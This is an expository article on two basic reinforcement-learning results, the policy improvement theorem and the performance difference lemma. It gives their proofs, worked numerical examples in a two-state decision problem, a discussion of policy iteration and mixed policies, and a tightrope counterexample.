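# The policy improvement theorem and the performance difference lemma

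## Decision problems, long-run value and advantage

The policy improvement theorem and the performance difference lemma are basic results in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions one after another to collect as much reward as possible over time. Both address whether a change in behaviour that looks better for one step is also better in the long run. The theorem gives a condition under which it is, and the lemma gives the exact size of the long-run gain or loss. The lecture notes *Approximate Planning* call the lemma "one of the most important identities in RL theory".

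The answer could be no for two reasons. The first is that a step can look better because it brings a larger immediate reward, but may lead to worse results afterwards. Scoring each step by its long-run consequences solves this problem but leaves a subtler one. Those consequences depend on what the decision maker does next, and the usual assumption is a return to the old behaviour. But the decision maker almost always plans to adopt the change permanently, perhaps in many situations at once, so the assumption behind the scores no longer holds.

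### The decision problem

Both results concern Markov decision processes, a model of sequential choice that came to reinforcement learning from optimal control. At each time step, the decision maker, or agent, is in some state $s$, picks an action $a$, receives a numerical reward $r(s,a)$, and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. RL Theory's *Introductions*, from a University of Alberta course, defines the model as a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the transition probabilities, the rewards and a discount factor $\gamma$.

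In a Markov decision process, the state has to include everything about the past that affects the future, as Sutton and Barto explain in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning. If a machine is more likely to break on its third day of continuous running, for example, the state has to include the number of days it has run. Puterman and Chan (2022) caution in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* that, despite the name, the sequence of states need not be a Markov chain. Rewards and transitions depend on the past only through the present state and action, but the agent's choices may depend on the whole history.

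A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action per state. Both kinds of policy choose actions using only the current state, not the history or the time step. Agarwal, Jiang and Kakade (2019) show in *Reinforcement Learning* that a finite discounted problem always has a deterministic policy of this kind that is best from every state, so the restriction does not exclude the best achievable value.

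The discount factor $\gamma$ is the number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay, so that a reward of 1 three steps from now counts as $\gamma^3$. The return of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards under it from the given start:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for an average over everything random: the starting state if it is random, the actions that $\pi$ draws, and the transitions. (Sutton and Barto use "return" for the sum along a single run, of which $J$ is the average.)

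A constant reward of 1 per step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the horizon factor, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. Discounting also limits how much distant rewards matter. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything after the first $H$ steps contributes at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$, a bound that RL Theory uses to define an "effective horizon". At $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards after the first 44 steps can add no more than 0.1 to a return that can be as high as 10. RL Theory concedes that a discounted sum may poorly describe what a decision maker wants, but uses it because the mathematics is simple and many of the results carry over to other objectives.

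### State values, action values and advantages

The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$. It satisfies a consistency condition, the Bellman equation, which comes from splitting the discounted sum after its first term. The sum from now on equals the present reward plus $\gamma$ times the sum from the next step on. Averaging both sides gives

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')\Big].$$

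There is one such equation for each state, and all of them are linear in the unknown values. In *Policy Iteration*, Van Roy (2025) writes them together as $V = r_\pi + \gamma P_\pi V$, where $r_\pi$ lists the expected reward in each state under $\pi$ and the matrix $P_\pi$ contains the transition probabilities under $\pi$. The only solution is $V^\pi = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r_\pi$. The inverse exists because multiplying a vector by $P_\pi$ only averages its entries. For any nonzero $x$, the largest entry of $\gamma P_\pi x$ in absolute value is therefore smaller than that of $x$, so $x - \gamma P_\pi x$ cannot be zero. Agarwal and colleagues give this argument for the matching system of action values.

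Sutton and Barto count one policy as at least as good as another only if its value is at least as high in every state. This standard leaves some pairs of policies unranked, because one policy can have a higher value in some states and a lower value in others. Comparing $J$ from a fixed start ranks every pair, but the ranking can change with the start.

The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ once in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards:

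$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

The immediate reward is only the first term of an action value. The second term accounts for how the next state affects all later rewards, assuming $\pi$ makes all the later choices. An action value therefore already includes the long-run consequences of departing from $\pi$ once.

A state's long-run value can be lower or higher than its immediate reward. In a small grid problem from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, an agent moves north, south, east or west at random, with $\gamma = 0.9$, and gets a reward of $-1$ whenever it hits the edge. Any move from one special cell earns a reward of 10, but the cell's value is only 8.8, because the move puts the agent near an edge that it will probably hit. Any move from another special cell earns 5, and that cell's value is 5.3, because the move puts the agent where it has a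 fair chance of reaching a special cell again.

The advantage is the gain from one departure:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) writes the subtracted term as $\sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,b)$, the average action value under $\pi$. This form makes it clear that the advantages average to zero under $\pi$ in every state. If $\pi$ is deterministic, the action it takes has zero advantage, and a positive advantage for another action means that taking that action once and then following $\pi$ gives a higher expected return than following $\pi$ throughout.

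A greedy policy takes, in each state, an action with the highest action value. Maximising $Q^\pi$ or $A^\pi$ gives the same result, since $V^\pi(s)$ does not depend on the action. Sutton and Barto note in *Dynamic Programming* that when several actions tie, the policy may split its probability among them in any way. The name is slightly misleading, because computer scientists use "greedy" for procedures that consider only immediate consequences. A greedy policy does look only one step ahead, but it values the next state by $V^\pi$.

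One more quantity records where a policy spends its time. The visit distribution is

$$d^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi),$$

the discounted share of time that $\pi$ spends in $s$ from the given start. Early visits count for more than late ones, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. The return is then the horizon factor times the average reward over this distribution:

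$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, r(s,a).$$

### The two-state example

Consider a numerical example with two states, Low and High, and $\gamma = 0.9$. In Low, "stay" gives a reward of 1 and remains in Low, while "invest" gives 0 and leads to High. In High, "stay" gives 2.5 and remains in High, while "harvest" gives 3 and leads to Low. Transitions and rewards are deterministic. The two "stay" actions can give different rewards because the definition of a Markov decision process does not require actions with the same name to behave alike in different states.

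Sutton and Barto describe a similar problem, in which a can-collecting robot's battery charge is either high or low. Recharging corresponds to "invest" because it earns no immediate reward, and the only reason to choose it is the state it leads to.

The current policy $\pi$ stays in Low and harvests in High. The Bellman equations are

$$V^\pi(\text{Low}) = 1 + 0.9\,V^\pi(\text{Low}), \qquad V^\pi(\text{High}) = 3 + 0.9\,V^\pi(\text{Low}).$$

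The equation for Low gives $V^\pi(\text{Low}) = 1/0.1 = 10$, and putting that into the equation for High gives $V^\pi(\text{High}) = 3 + 9 = 12$.

The visit distribution gives the same answer. Starting from High, the current policy spends one step there and the rest of the time in Low, so the discounted shares are 0.1 for High and 0.9 for Low. The average reward is $0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.2$, and multiplying by ten gives 12. Starting from Low, the current policy never reaches High.

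These are plain discounted sums, but some papers scale them differently. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, multiply all values by $1-\gamma$, which keeps them on the same scale as a single reward. Agarwal and colleagues do the same. In their units the two states are worth 1 and 1.2. Dividing their state values, action values and advantages by $1-\gamma$ converts them to the convention used here. The visit distribution has the same definition in both conventions, so it needs no conversion. At $\gamma = 0.9$, forgetting to convert makes a formula wrong by a factor of 10.

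We can now compute the action values from the state values. Investing in Low is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 12 = 10.8$, and staying in High is worth $2.5 + 0.9 \times 12 = 13.3$.

| State | Action | Immediate reward | Next state | Action value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | stay (current) | 1 | Low | 10 | 0 |
| Low | invest | 0 | High | 10.8 | +0.8 |
| High | harvest (current) | 3 | Low | 12 | 0 |
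| High | stay | 2.5 | High | 13.3 | +1.3 |

Choosing by immediate reward leaves the current policy unchanged, because the policy already takes the action with the higher reward in each state (1 rather than 0 in Low, and 3 rather than 2.5 in High). Choosing by action value changes both actions, so the greedy policy invests in Low and stays in High.

How much the two ways of choosing disagree depends on $\gamma$. Under the current policy, High is worth 2 more than Low for any $\gamma$, because runs from the two states differ only in their first reward, which is 3 from High and 1 from Low, and both continue in Low. The advantage of investing in Low is therefore $2\gamma - 1$, and that of staying in High is $2\gamma - 0.5$. If $\gamma$ is below 0.25, both advantages are negative and the greedy policy is the same as the current one. If $\gamma$ is between 0.25 and 0.5, the greedy policy changes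 only the action in High, and if $\gamma$ is above 0.5, it changes the action in both states.

Each advantage is the discounted sum of the differences between two sequences of rewards. Investing once from Low yields 0, 3, 1, 1 and so on, instead of 1 at every step. This loses 1 now and gains 2 one step later, so the advantage is $-1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 0.8$. Staying once in High yields 2.5, 3, 1, 1 and so on, instead of 3, 1, 1, 1 and so on. This loses 0.5 now and gains 2 one step later, so the advantage is $-0.5 + 0.9 \times 2 = 1.3$.

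Both new sequences have a harvest as their second action, because the current policy makes every choice after the departure. The greedy policy never harvests; it goes to High and stays there, collecting 2.5 at every step. Neither calculation covers that behavior, so the advantages +0.8 and +1.3 measure the gains from single departures, not from adopting the greedy policy. The policy improvement theorem still guarantees that adopting it cannot lower the return from either state, and the performance difference lemma expresses the exact gain in terms of these two advantages.

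## The policy improvement theorem and its proof

Suppose an agent takes one action from a changed policy $\pi'$ and then goes back to the current policy $\pi$ for good. Starting from state $s$, its expected return is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the actions of $\pi'$. The policy improvement theorem says that if this average is at least $V^\pi(s)$ in every state, then following $\pi'$ permanently is at least as good as following $\pi$, whatever the starting state:

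$$\text{if } \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a) \ge V^\pi(s) \text{ for every } s, \text{ then } V^{\pi'}(s) \ge V^\pi(s) \text{ for every } s.$$

The difference between the two sides of the condition is the one-step gain,

$$g(s) = \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\,A^\pi(s,a),$$

so the condition is that $g(s) \ge 0$ everywhere. The changed policy may give some probability to actions with negative advantages, provided that better actions in the same state make up for them. A gain in one state cannot make up for a loss in another.

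Sutton and Barto prove the theorem for deterministic policies in *Dynamic Programming* and note that it extends to stochastic ones. Oren, van der Vaart and colleagues (2024) state the stochastic version directly in *Value Improved Actor Critic Algorithms*. On strict improvement, Sutton and Barto say that a positive one-step gain in a state raises the value of that state, while Oren and colleagues say only that the value of at least one state rises. The stronger version is correct, and the proof will show that the value of $s$ rises by at least $g(s)$. Values also rise in every state from which $\pi'$ can reach a state with a positive gain, and they stay the same everywhere else.

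### Replacing the policy one step at a time

Let $W_n(s)$ be the expected return from $s$ when the agent follows $\pi'$ for the first $n$ steps and $\pi$ from then on. Then $W_0 = V^\pi$, and $W_1(s) = V^\pi(s) + g(s)$ is the average in the condition.

Now compare an agent that returns to $\pi$ after $n$ steps with one that returns after $n+1$. For the first $n$ steps both follow $\pi'$, so they expect the same rewards and reach each state $s_n$ with the same probability. From there, the agent that returns at once expects $V^\pi(s_n)$. The agent that uses $\pi'$ once more expects $V^\pi(s_n) + g(s_n)$. Discounting the difference back to the start gives

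$$W_{n+1}(s) - W_n(s) = \gamma^n\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[g(s_n) \mid s_0 = s\big] \ge 0.$$

Each further step of $\pi'$ therefore never lowers the expected return. As $n$ grows, $W_n(s)$ approaches $V^{\pi'}(s)$, because the two behaviours differ only after step $n$, and the discounted rewards from then on become negligible. Hence $V^\pi \le W_1 \le W_2 \le \dots \le V^{\pi'}$ in every state. Since $W_1 = V^\pi + g$, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the value of $s$ by at least $g(s)$.

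Action values assume that the agent returns to the old policy $\pi$ after one action, but an agent that changes policy permanently never returns. The proof therefore compares only agents that do return to $\pi$, so $Q^\pi$ gives the correct value in each comparison. The permanent change is the limit of these temporary changes as they last longer.

In the two-state example, let $\pi'$ invest in Low and stay in High. Suppose the agent follows $\pi'$ for 0, 1, 2 or 3 steps and $\pi$ afterwards. Starting from High, the returns are 12, 13.3, 14.47 and 15.52, rising towards 25 as the number of steps grows. Starting from Low, they are 10, 10.8, 11.97 and 13.02, rising towards 22.5. The proof uses only that no increment is negative, and summing the increments gives the performance difference lemma.

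Each step of the proof uses a different assumption. Valuing the future from $s_n$ at $V^\pi(s_n)$ requires the Markov property, because that value must not depend on how the agent reached $s_n$. Showing that the increment is non-negative requires exact action values and a non-negative gain in every state that $\pi'$ can reach, because $s_n$ could be any of them.

The limit requires bounded rewards and $\gamma < 1$. Sutton and Barto replace this step with an ellipsis. Flemming (2024) fills it in, in *Notes on finite MDPs, Bellman equations and policy improvement à la Sutton/Barto*, by showing that the leftover term after $N+1$ steps has absolute value at most $\gamma^{N+1}\max_s |V^\pi(s)|$. Without discounting, this term may not go to zero, and the theorem can fail.

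### The same proof with the Bellman operator

A shorter version treats all states at once. Define the Bellman operator of $\pi'$ by

$$T_{\pi'}V = r_{\pi'} + \gamma P_{\pi'}V.$$

It gives the expected return from one step of $\pi'$ when $V$ scores the next state. The theorem's condition is then $T_{\pi'}V^\pi \ge V^\pi$.

The operator is monotone: if $V \ge U$ in every state, then $T_{\pi'}V \ge T_{\pi'}U$, because $P_{\pi'}$ has no negative entries. Applying $T_{\pi'}$ to both sides of the condition again and again gives

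$$V^\pi \le T_{\pi'}V^\pi \le T_{\pi'}^2V^\pi \le \cdots$$

The $n$th term is $W_n$. Each application of $T_{\pi'}$ also multiplies the largest difference between two value functions by at most $\gamma$, so the sequence converges to the operator's only fixed point, $V^{\pi'}$. The proof also works with the inequalities reversed, so if $T_{\pi'}V^\pi \le V^\pi$ in every state, then $V^{\pi'} \le V^\pi$ in every state.

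### Greedy policies and policy iteration

A greedy policy always meets the condition. In each state, $V^\pi(s)$ is a weighted average of the action values, and the greedy policy picks an action with the largest value, which cannot be below the average. This assumes that the agent can choose its action in each state separately.

Suppose the greedy policy does not improve on the value of the current policy $\pi$ in any state. Then its one-step gains are all zero, since a positive $g(s)$ would have raised the value of $s$. So no action in any state has a positive advantage. Hence $T_\mu V^\pi \le V^\pi$ for any other policy $\mu$, and the same proof with the inequalities reversed gives $V^\mu \le V^\pi$. Therefore $\pi$ is optimal.

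Sutton and Barto reach this conclusion by another route. They note that $V^\pi$ now satisfies the Bellman optimality equation,

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big],$$

and infer that $\pi$ is optimal. Flemming objects that the inference also needs a proof that the equation has no other solution, and supplies one. The result is a usable test: with $\gamma < 1$, a policy is optimal if and only if it is greedy for its own action values.

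These facts lead to policy iteration, an algorithm that computes the values of the current policy, switches to a greedy policy, and repeats until the values stop rising. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $k^n$ deterministic policies. Each round before the last produces a strictly better one, so none can recur and the algorithm must end at an optimal policy. When actions tie, a program should keep the current one, or it could alternate forever between equally good policies. Both the theorem and the algorithm go back to Richard Bellman's work on Markovian decision processes in 1957 and Ronald Howard's 1960 book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes*.

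In the two-state example, policy iteration reaches an optimal policy after one improvement. Under the new policy, Low is worth 22.5 and High 25. Taking the old action once and then following the new policy would be worth only 21.25 in Low and 23.25 in High. In Sutton and Barto's larger example, a car-rental manager earns $10 per rental and can move up to five cars a night between two locations for $2 each. Each location holds at most 20 cars, so there are 441 states. Starting from the policy of never moving a car, policy iteration finds an optimal policy after four improvements.

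The test for optimality has to cover every state. Lowering the discount factor in the two-state example to 0.45 makes the current policy worth 1.82 in Low and 3.82 in High. Investing in Low then has an advantage of $-0.1$, so the greedy policy changes only the action in High. The value of High rises to 4.55, while the value of Low stays at 1.82. Someone who tracked only the return from Low would see no gain and stop, even though investing in Low and staying in High is worth 2.05 from Low. Policy iteration finds this better policy in its second round.

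The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. With the same numbers, the policy that changes both actions is better than the original in both states, although its one-step gain in Low is negative.

### Partial switches and mixtures

The greedy policy makes every available improvement at once, but the theorem does not require this. Call an action with a positive advantage an improving switch. Mansour and Singh (1999), in *On the Complexity of Policy Iteration*, state as a known result that any non-empty set of improving switches, with at most one per state, produces a strictly better policy. This follows directly from the theorem, because the one-step gain is positive in the states that switch and zero in the others. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the two-state example has two improving switches and so three ways to improve:

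| Policy | Value of Low | Value of High |
|---|---|---|
| Current (stay in Low, harvest in High) | 10 | 12 |
| Only Low switched | 14.21 | 15.79 |
| Only High switched | 10 | 25 |
| Both switched | 22.5 | 25 |

Switching only High gains nothing for an agent that starts in Low, because it never gets to High. Switching only Low gains 4.21 from the same start. Switching both gains 12.5, more than the sum of the separate gains, because investing is worth far more when the agent stays in High afterwards.

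Neither single switch is better than the other in both states. Mansour and Singh prove that two policies can always be ranked if they differ in only one state, but the policies produced by these two switches differ in both.

The choice of switches matters for how long policy iteration can take. With $n$ states and two actions, making one switch per round can take a number of rounds on the order of $2^n$ if an adversary picks the switches. For the greedy version, which makes them all, Mansour and Singh prove an upper bound proportional to $2^n/n$. Their argument separates rounds by the number of states with an improving switch:

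- If at most $n/3$ states have one, the round belongs to a small class, because the same set of states cannot come up twice and there are at most about $3 \cdot 2^n/n$ sets of that size.
- If more than $n/3$ states have one, the round rules out at least $n/3$ policies that the algorithm has yet to visit or has just left, so there can be at most $3 \cdot 2^n/n$ such rounds.

Accepting each improving switch with probability one half lowers the worst-case bound to the order of $2^{0.78n}$ rounds, with probability very close to 1. All these bounds hold for any discount factor, but they are much larger than the number of rounds usually seen in practice. Mansour and Singh found it difficult to construct problems on which the greedy version took more than $n$ rounds.

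An agent can also move only part of the way toward the greedy policy $\pi'$ in every state. Let $\pi_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\pi + \alpha\pi'$ be the mixture that at each step follows $\pi'$ with probability $\alpha$ and $\pi$ otherwise. The advantages of $\pi$ average to zero under $\pi$, so the one-step gain of the mixture is $\alpha g(s)$. This is never negative, so the theorem applies for any $\alpha$ above 0. With $\alpha = 0.1$ in the two-state example, the value of Low rises from 10 to 10.85 and that of High from 12 to 12.90. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, could find no earlier explicit statement of this result for mixtures, although several well-known proofs contain it, including one by Kakade and Langford.

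### Why mixing can fail with a longer lookahead

A policy can also be greedy over several steps. With a lookahead of $h$ steps, the agent finds the best plan for the next $h$ actions, using $V^\pi$ to value the state at the end, and takes the plan's first action. Switching entirely to such a policy never lowers the value of any state, but Efroni and colleagues show that a mixture of it and the current policy can be worse than the current policy, even with exact values.

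Their counterexample is about walking a tightrope. The agent starts in front of the rope, where it can hesitate and stay there, or step forward onto the rope. On the rope, stepping forward leads to the goal and hesitating leads to a fall. All four actions give a reward of 0. After reaching the goal, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and after a fall it receives $-c$ at every step forever.

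Suppose the current policy always hesitates, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $c = 2$. Reaching the goal is worth 10 and falling is worth $-20$. Being on the rope is worth $0.9 \times (-20) = -18$ under the current policy, because the agent will hesitate there and fall. In front of the rope, the agent stays put and receives no reward, so that state is worth 0.

Looking two steps ahead, the agent sees that stepping forward twice leads to the goal, which is worth $0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$ from the start. The two-step greedy policy therefore always steps forward. Now mix the two policies equally:

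| Starting state | Always hesitate | Always step forward | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the rope | 0 | 8.1 | −3.68 |
| On the rope | −18 | 9 | −4.5 |

On the rope, the mixture reaches the goal half the time and falls half the time, so its value there is $0.9 \times (0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 20) = -4.5$. In front of the rope, its value $v$ satisfies $v = 0.9 \times (0.5v - 0.5 \times 4.5)$, which gives $v = -3.68$. This is worse than hesitating forever, which has value $0$.

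Because the agent chooses between the policies at random at every step, it often begins the two-step plan without finishing it, and the plan is worth starting only if the agent will finish it. If it instead tossed a coin once at the start and kept to one policy, its expected return would be halfway between 0 and 8.1.

The policy improvement theorem does not apply here because its condition fails in front of the rope. Stepping forward once and then returning to the current policy is worth $0.9 \times (-18) = -16.2$, well below 0. The one-step greedy policy avoids the problem by changing only the action on the rope. After that change, being on the rope is worth 9, and stepping onto it becomes an improving switch in the next round.

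With $c = 2$, mixing in the two-step policy improves the value at the start state only if $\alpha$ is above two thirds. A larger $c$ raises this threshold, and for any $\alpha$ below 1, a large enough $c$ makes the mixture worse than the current policy. Efroni and colleagues conclude that, for lookaheads of two or more steps, only full adoption ($\alpha = 1$) is guaranteed not to make the policy worse.

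They also prove a result for policies that blend lookaheads of all lengths. A parameter $\kappa$ sets the weight on longer lookaheads, from one step at $\kappa = 0$ to the entire future at $\kappa = 1$. Mixing is safe in every problem exactly when $\alpha \ge \kappa$. Their learning algorithm has to make small updates, so it uses the theorem's condition as a check. It moves towards the longer-sighted action only if that action's ordinary value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is at least $V^\pi(s)$, and otherwise moves towards the one-step greedy action.

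### The largest improvement, and improvements that shrink

The theorem guarantees that a greedy policy is no worse than the current one, but not that it is the best available change. In *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, Oren and colleagues define an optimal improvement as one that raises the value of every state as far as any single update could. If the update may change the policy in every state, this means finding an optimal policy.

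The definition is more informative when the update may change the policy in only some states. Oren and colleagues prove that finding the best such update is equivalent to solving a smaller decision problem with decisions only in those states. When the agent leaves them, it follows $\pi$ until it returns, and the whole path counts as a single transition in the smaller problem. If the policy may change only in Low in the two-state example, investing leads to High, where the agent harvests and returns to Low two steps after leaving. The value of Low under this choice satisfies $v = 0.9 \times 3 + 0.81v$, so $v = 14.21$.

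A cruder version of the smaller problem ends as soon as the agent leaves the changeable states, and gives it a final reward equal to $V^\pi$ of the state it has entered. In the example, investing is then worth only its ordinary action value, 10.8, because the calculation leaves out every later visit to Low. Oren and colleagues show that, in general, the value of the cruder problem lies between the highest ordinary action value and the value of the best update.

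Greedy improvement ignores the effect of repeating an action on later visits to a state, so it can choose the wrong action even when only one state's action may change. Suppose that an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ currently idles for a reward of 0. It could instead cash out, which gives a reward of 2 and ends all further rewards, or work, which gives a reward of 1 and keeps it in the same state. The current policy has value 0, so the action values are 2 for cashing out and 1 for working. The greedy policy therefore cashes out and has value 2, although working at every step would have value 10. A second round of policy iteration switches to working, because working once and then cashing out has value $1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$, which is more than 2.

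Repeated improvement does not always lead to an optimal policy. The proof that policy iteration ends relies on there being finitely many deterministic policies. There are infinitely many stochastic policies, so an algorithm that searches among them can keep improving by smaller and smaller amounts without ever approaching the best one.

The 2024 paper by Oren and colleagues gives a simple example. An agent makes one choice between a reward of 1 and a reward of 2, and its initial policy gives each a probability of one half. Each update moves the policy part of the way towards the softmax policy, which chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their values and here picks the better reward 73% of the time. If each update goes halfway, the expected reward rises from 1.5 to 1.62, 1.67 and 1.70. Every update is a strict improvement, but the limit is 1.73 rather than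 2. (The update rule counts as an improvement rule for all policies because it jumps straight to the greedy policy whenever the current one is already at least as good as softmax.)

Oren and colleagues use the term greedification operator for a rule that raises the average action value in at least one state and lowers it in none, unless the policy is already greedy. If the action values are exact, every such change improves the policy, by the policy improvement theorem. To converge to an optimal policy, the rule must at least approach a greedy policy when applied repeatedly to fixed action values. This condition is not sufficient, because the action values change with the policy. If two mediocre actions keep swapping ranks, a rule that always moves to the action ranked just above the current one can alternate between them forever and never select the best one.

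The paper gives two conditions that do ensure convergence in problems with a finite horizon and finitely many actions. The first is that, for given action values, the gain from each update stays above a fixed positive amount until the policy is greedy. Rules that produce deterministic policies satisfy this condition because a finite set of action values has a smallest non-zero difference. The second is that the policy approaches a greedy one whenever the action values converge. The planning algorithm Gumbel MuZero uses an update that satisfies the second condition. The update multiplies each action's probability by an exponential factor that increases with the action's value, so a better action keeps gaining probability relative to worse ones as long as its initial probability is not zero.

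## The performance difference lemma

The proof of the improvement theorem compared an agent that returns to $\pi$ after $n$ steps with one that returns a step later, and found a difference of $\gamma^n\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[g(s_n)]$. Adding these differences over all $n$ gives the full effect of switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ for good. The result is the performance difference lemma:

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi'}(s)\sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\,A^\pi(s,a).$$

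The lemma holds for any two policies, whatever the signs of the advantages. The inner sum is the one-step gain $g(s)$, so the long-run gain is the horizon factor times the average one-step gain over the states that $\pi'$ visits. Kakade and Langford multiply all values by $1-\gamma$, but their formula looks the same because this scales both sides equally.

The right-hand side also has the same form as the formula for the return in terms of visits, with advantages in place of rewards. Wu (2025), in *Policy Optimization Algorithms in a Unified Framework*, uses this resemblance to guess the lemma before proving it. Suppose we replace each action's reward in the two-state example with its advantage under the current policy. Investing in Low then has a reward of 0.8, staying in High has a reward of 1.3, and the current policy's two actions have a reward of zero. The current policy therefore has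 a return of zero, and any other policy's return equals its return in the original problem minus the current policy's.

### Proofs and other forms

The standard proof adds and subtracts $V^\pi$ along a path. Take a single run $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$ and consider the sum

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[r(s_t,a_t)+\gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})-V^\pi(s_t)\big] = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) - V^\pi(s_0) + \gamma^T V^\pi(s_T).$$

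For each $t$ strictly between 0 and $T$, $V^\pi(s_t)$ appears once with weight $\gamma^t$ and once with weight $-\gamma^t$, so the two terms cancel. Only the first and last value terms remain, and the last goes to zero as $T$ grows. This argument uses only algebra, so it holds for every run.

Now average over the runs that $\pi'$ produces. Given $s_t$ and $a_t$, the bracket on the left averages to $Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) - V^\pi(s_t)$, which is the advantage. The right-hand side averages to $J(\pi') - J(\pi)$, because both policies begin from the same start. MIT's *Recitation 8 Handout* (2022) gives this proof as the solution to an exercise. (One line of the solution adds the starting value where it should subtract it, but the final line is correct.)

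Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, proves the lemma by recursion instead. Insert between the two policies an agent that takes one step of $\pi'$ and then returns to $\pi$. This splits the difference in values into two parts:

$$V^{\pi'}(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0) = g(s_0) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[V^{\pi'}(s_1) - V^\pi(s_1)\big].$$

The second part is the same difference one step later, so applying the equation to it again, and repeating this indefinitely, gives the discounted sum. The notation in Sun's note is easy to mix up, because there the visits come from policy $\pi$ and the advantages from policy $\pi'$.

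The recursion is linear, so matrix algebra solves it for all states at once. The Bellman equation for $\pi'$ is $(I-\gamma P_{\pi'})V^{\pi'} = r_{\pi'}$. Subtracting $(I-\gamma P_{\pi'})V^\pi$ from both sides leaves $r_{\pi'} + \gamma P_{\pi'}V^\pi - V^\pi$ on the right, which is $g$. Hence

$$V^{\pi'} - V^\pi = (I-\gamma P_{\pi'})^{-1} g.$$

The inverse equals $I + \gamma P_{\pi'} + \gamma^2 P_{\pi'}^2 + \cdots$. Each row therefore lists the expected discounted visits to each state from one starting state, where a visit at time $t$ counts as $\gamma^t$. The entries in a row add up to the horizon factor, $1/(1-\gamma)$, and dividing them by this factor gives the visit distribution.

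In the two-state example, let $\pi'$ invest in Low and stay in High. Starting from Low it visits Low once and then remains in High, which gives 1 discounted visit to Low and $0.9/0.1 = 9$ to High. Starting from High it makes 10 discounted visits to High. With the states in the order Low, High, the matrix form is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 9\\ 0 & 10\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\ 1.3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}12.5\\ 13\end{pmatrix}.$$

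From Low the gain is $0.8 + 9 \times 1.3 = 12.5$, which matches the difference between the values 22.5 and 10. From High it is 13, which matches 25 minus 12.

For a problem that ends after $H$ steps, the same argument needs no discounting and no limit, because the value after the last step is zero. Values and advantages then depend on the time step $h$ as well as the state:

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[A_h^\pi(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

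Suppose the two-state example lasts three steps, without discounting. Starting from Low, the current policy collects 3 and the changed policy collects $0 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 5$. The advantages along the new path are $+1$ for investing, $+1.5$ for staying in High at the second step and $-0.5$ for staying there at the last, when harvesting would not reduce later rewards. They add up to 2, the difference between the two totals.

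### Old advantages, new visits

The advantages in the lemma belong to the old policy and the visits belong to the new one. Exchanging the policies and changing the sign gives a second formula for the same difference:

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,A^{\pi'}(s,a).$$

Starting from Low, the old policy makes 10 discounted visits to Low and always stays there. Under the new policy's values, staying in Low once has an advantage of $21.25 - 22.5 = -1.25$, so the gain is again $10 \times 1.25 = 12.5$. Both formulas take the visits from one policy and the advantages from the other. Taking both from the old policy would give $10 \times 0.8 = 8$ for the greedy change. Learning algorithms use this approximation because they have data only from the old policy. Taking both from the new policy would always give zero, since a policy's advantages average to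 zero under its own actions.

Which formula is more convenient depends on what a learner can observe. In imitation learning, an agent tries to match an expert's return by learning from the expert's choices. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, write the learner's shortfall as a sum over the states the learner visits, weighted by the expert's action values. They choose this form because their learner can ask the expert what to do in those states.

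This creates a circular problem, because changing the learner's policy also changes the states over which the formula measures its error. Viano and colleagues avoid it by learning the policy one time step at a time, starting with the first. The states the learner reaches at step $h$ depend only on its choices at earlier steps, which are already fixed.

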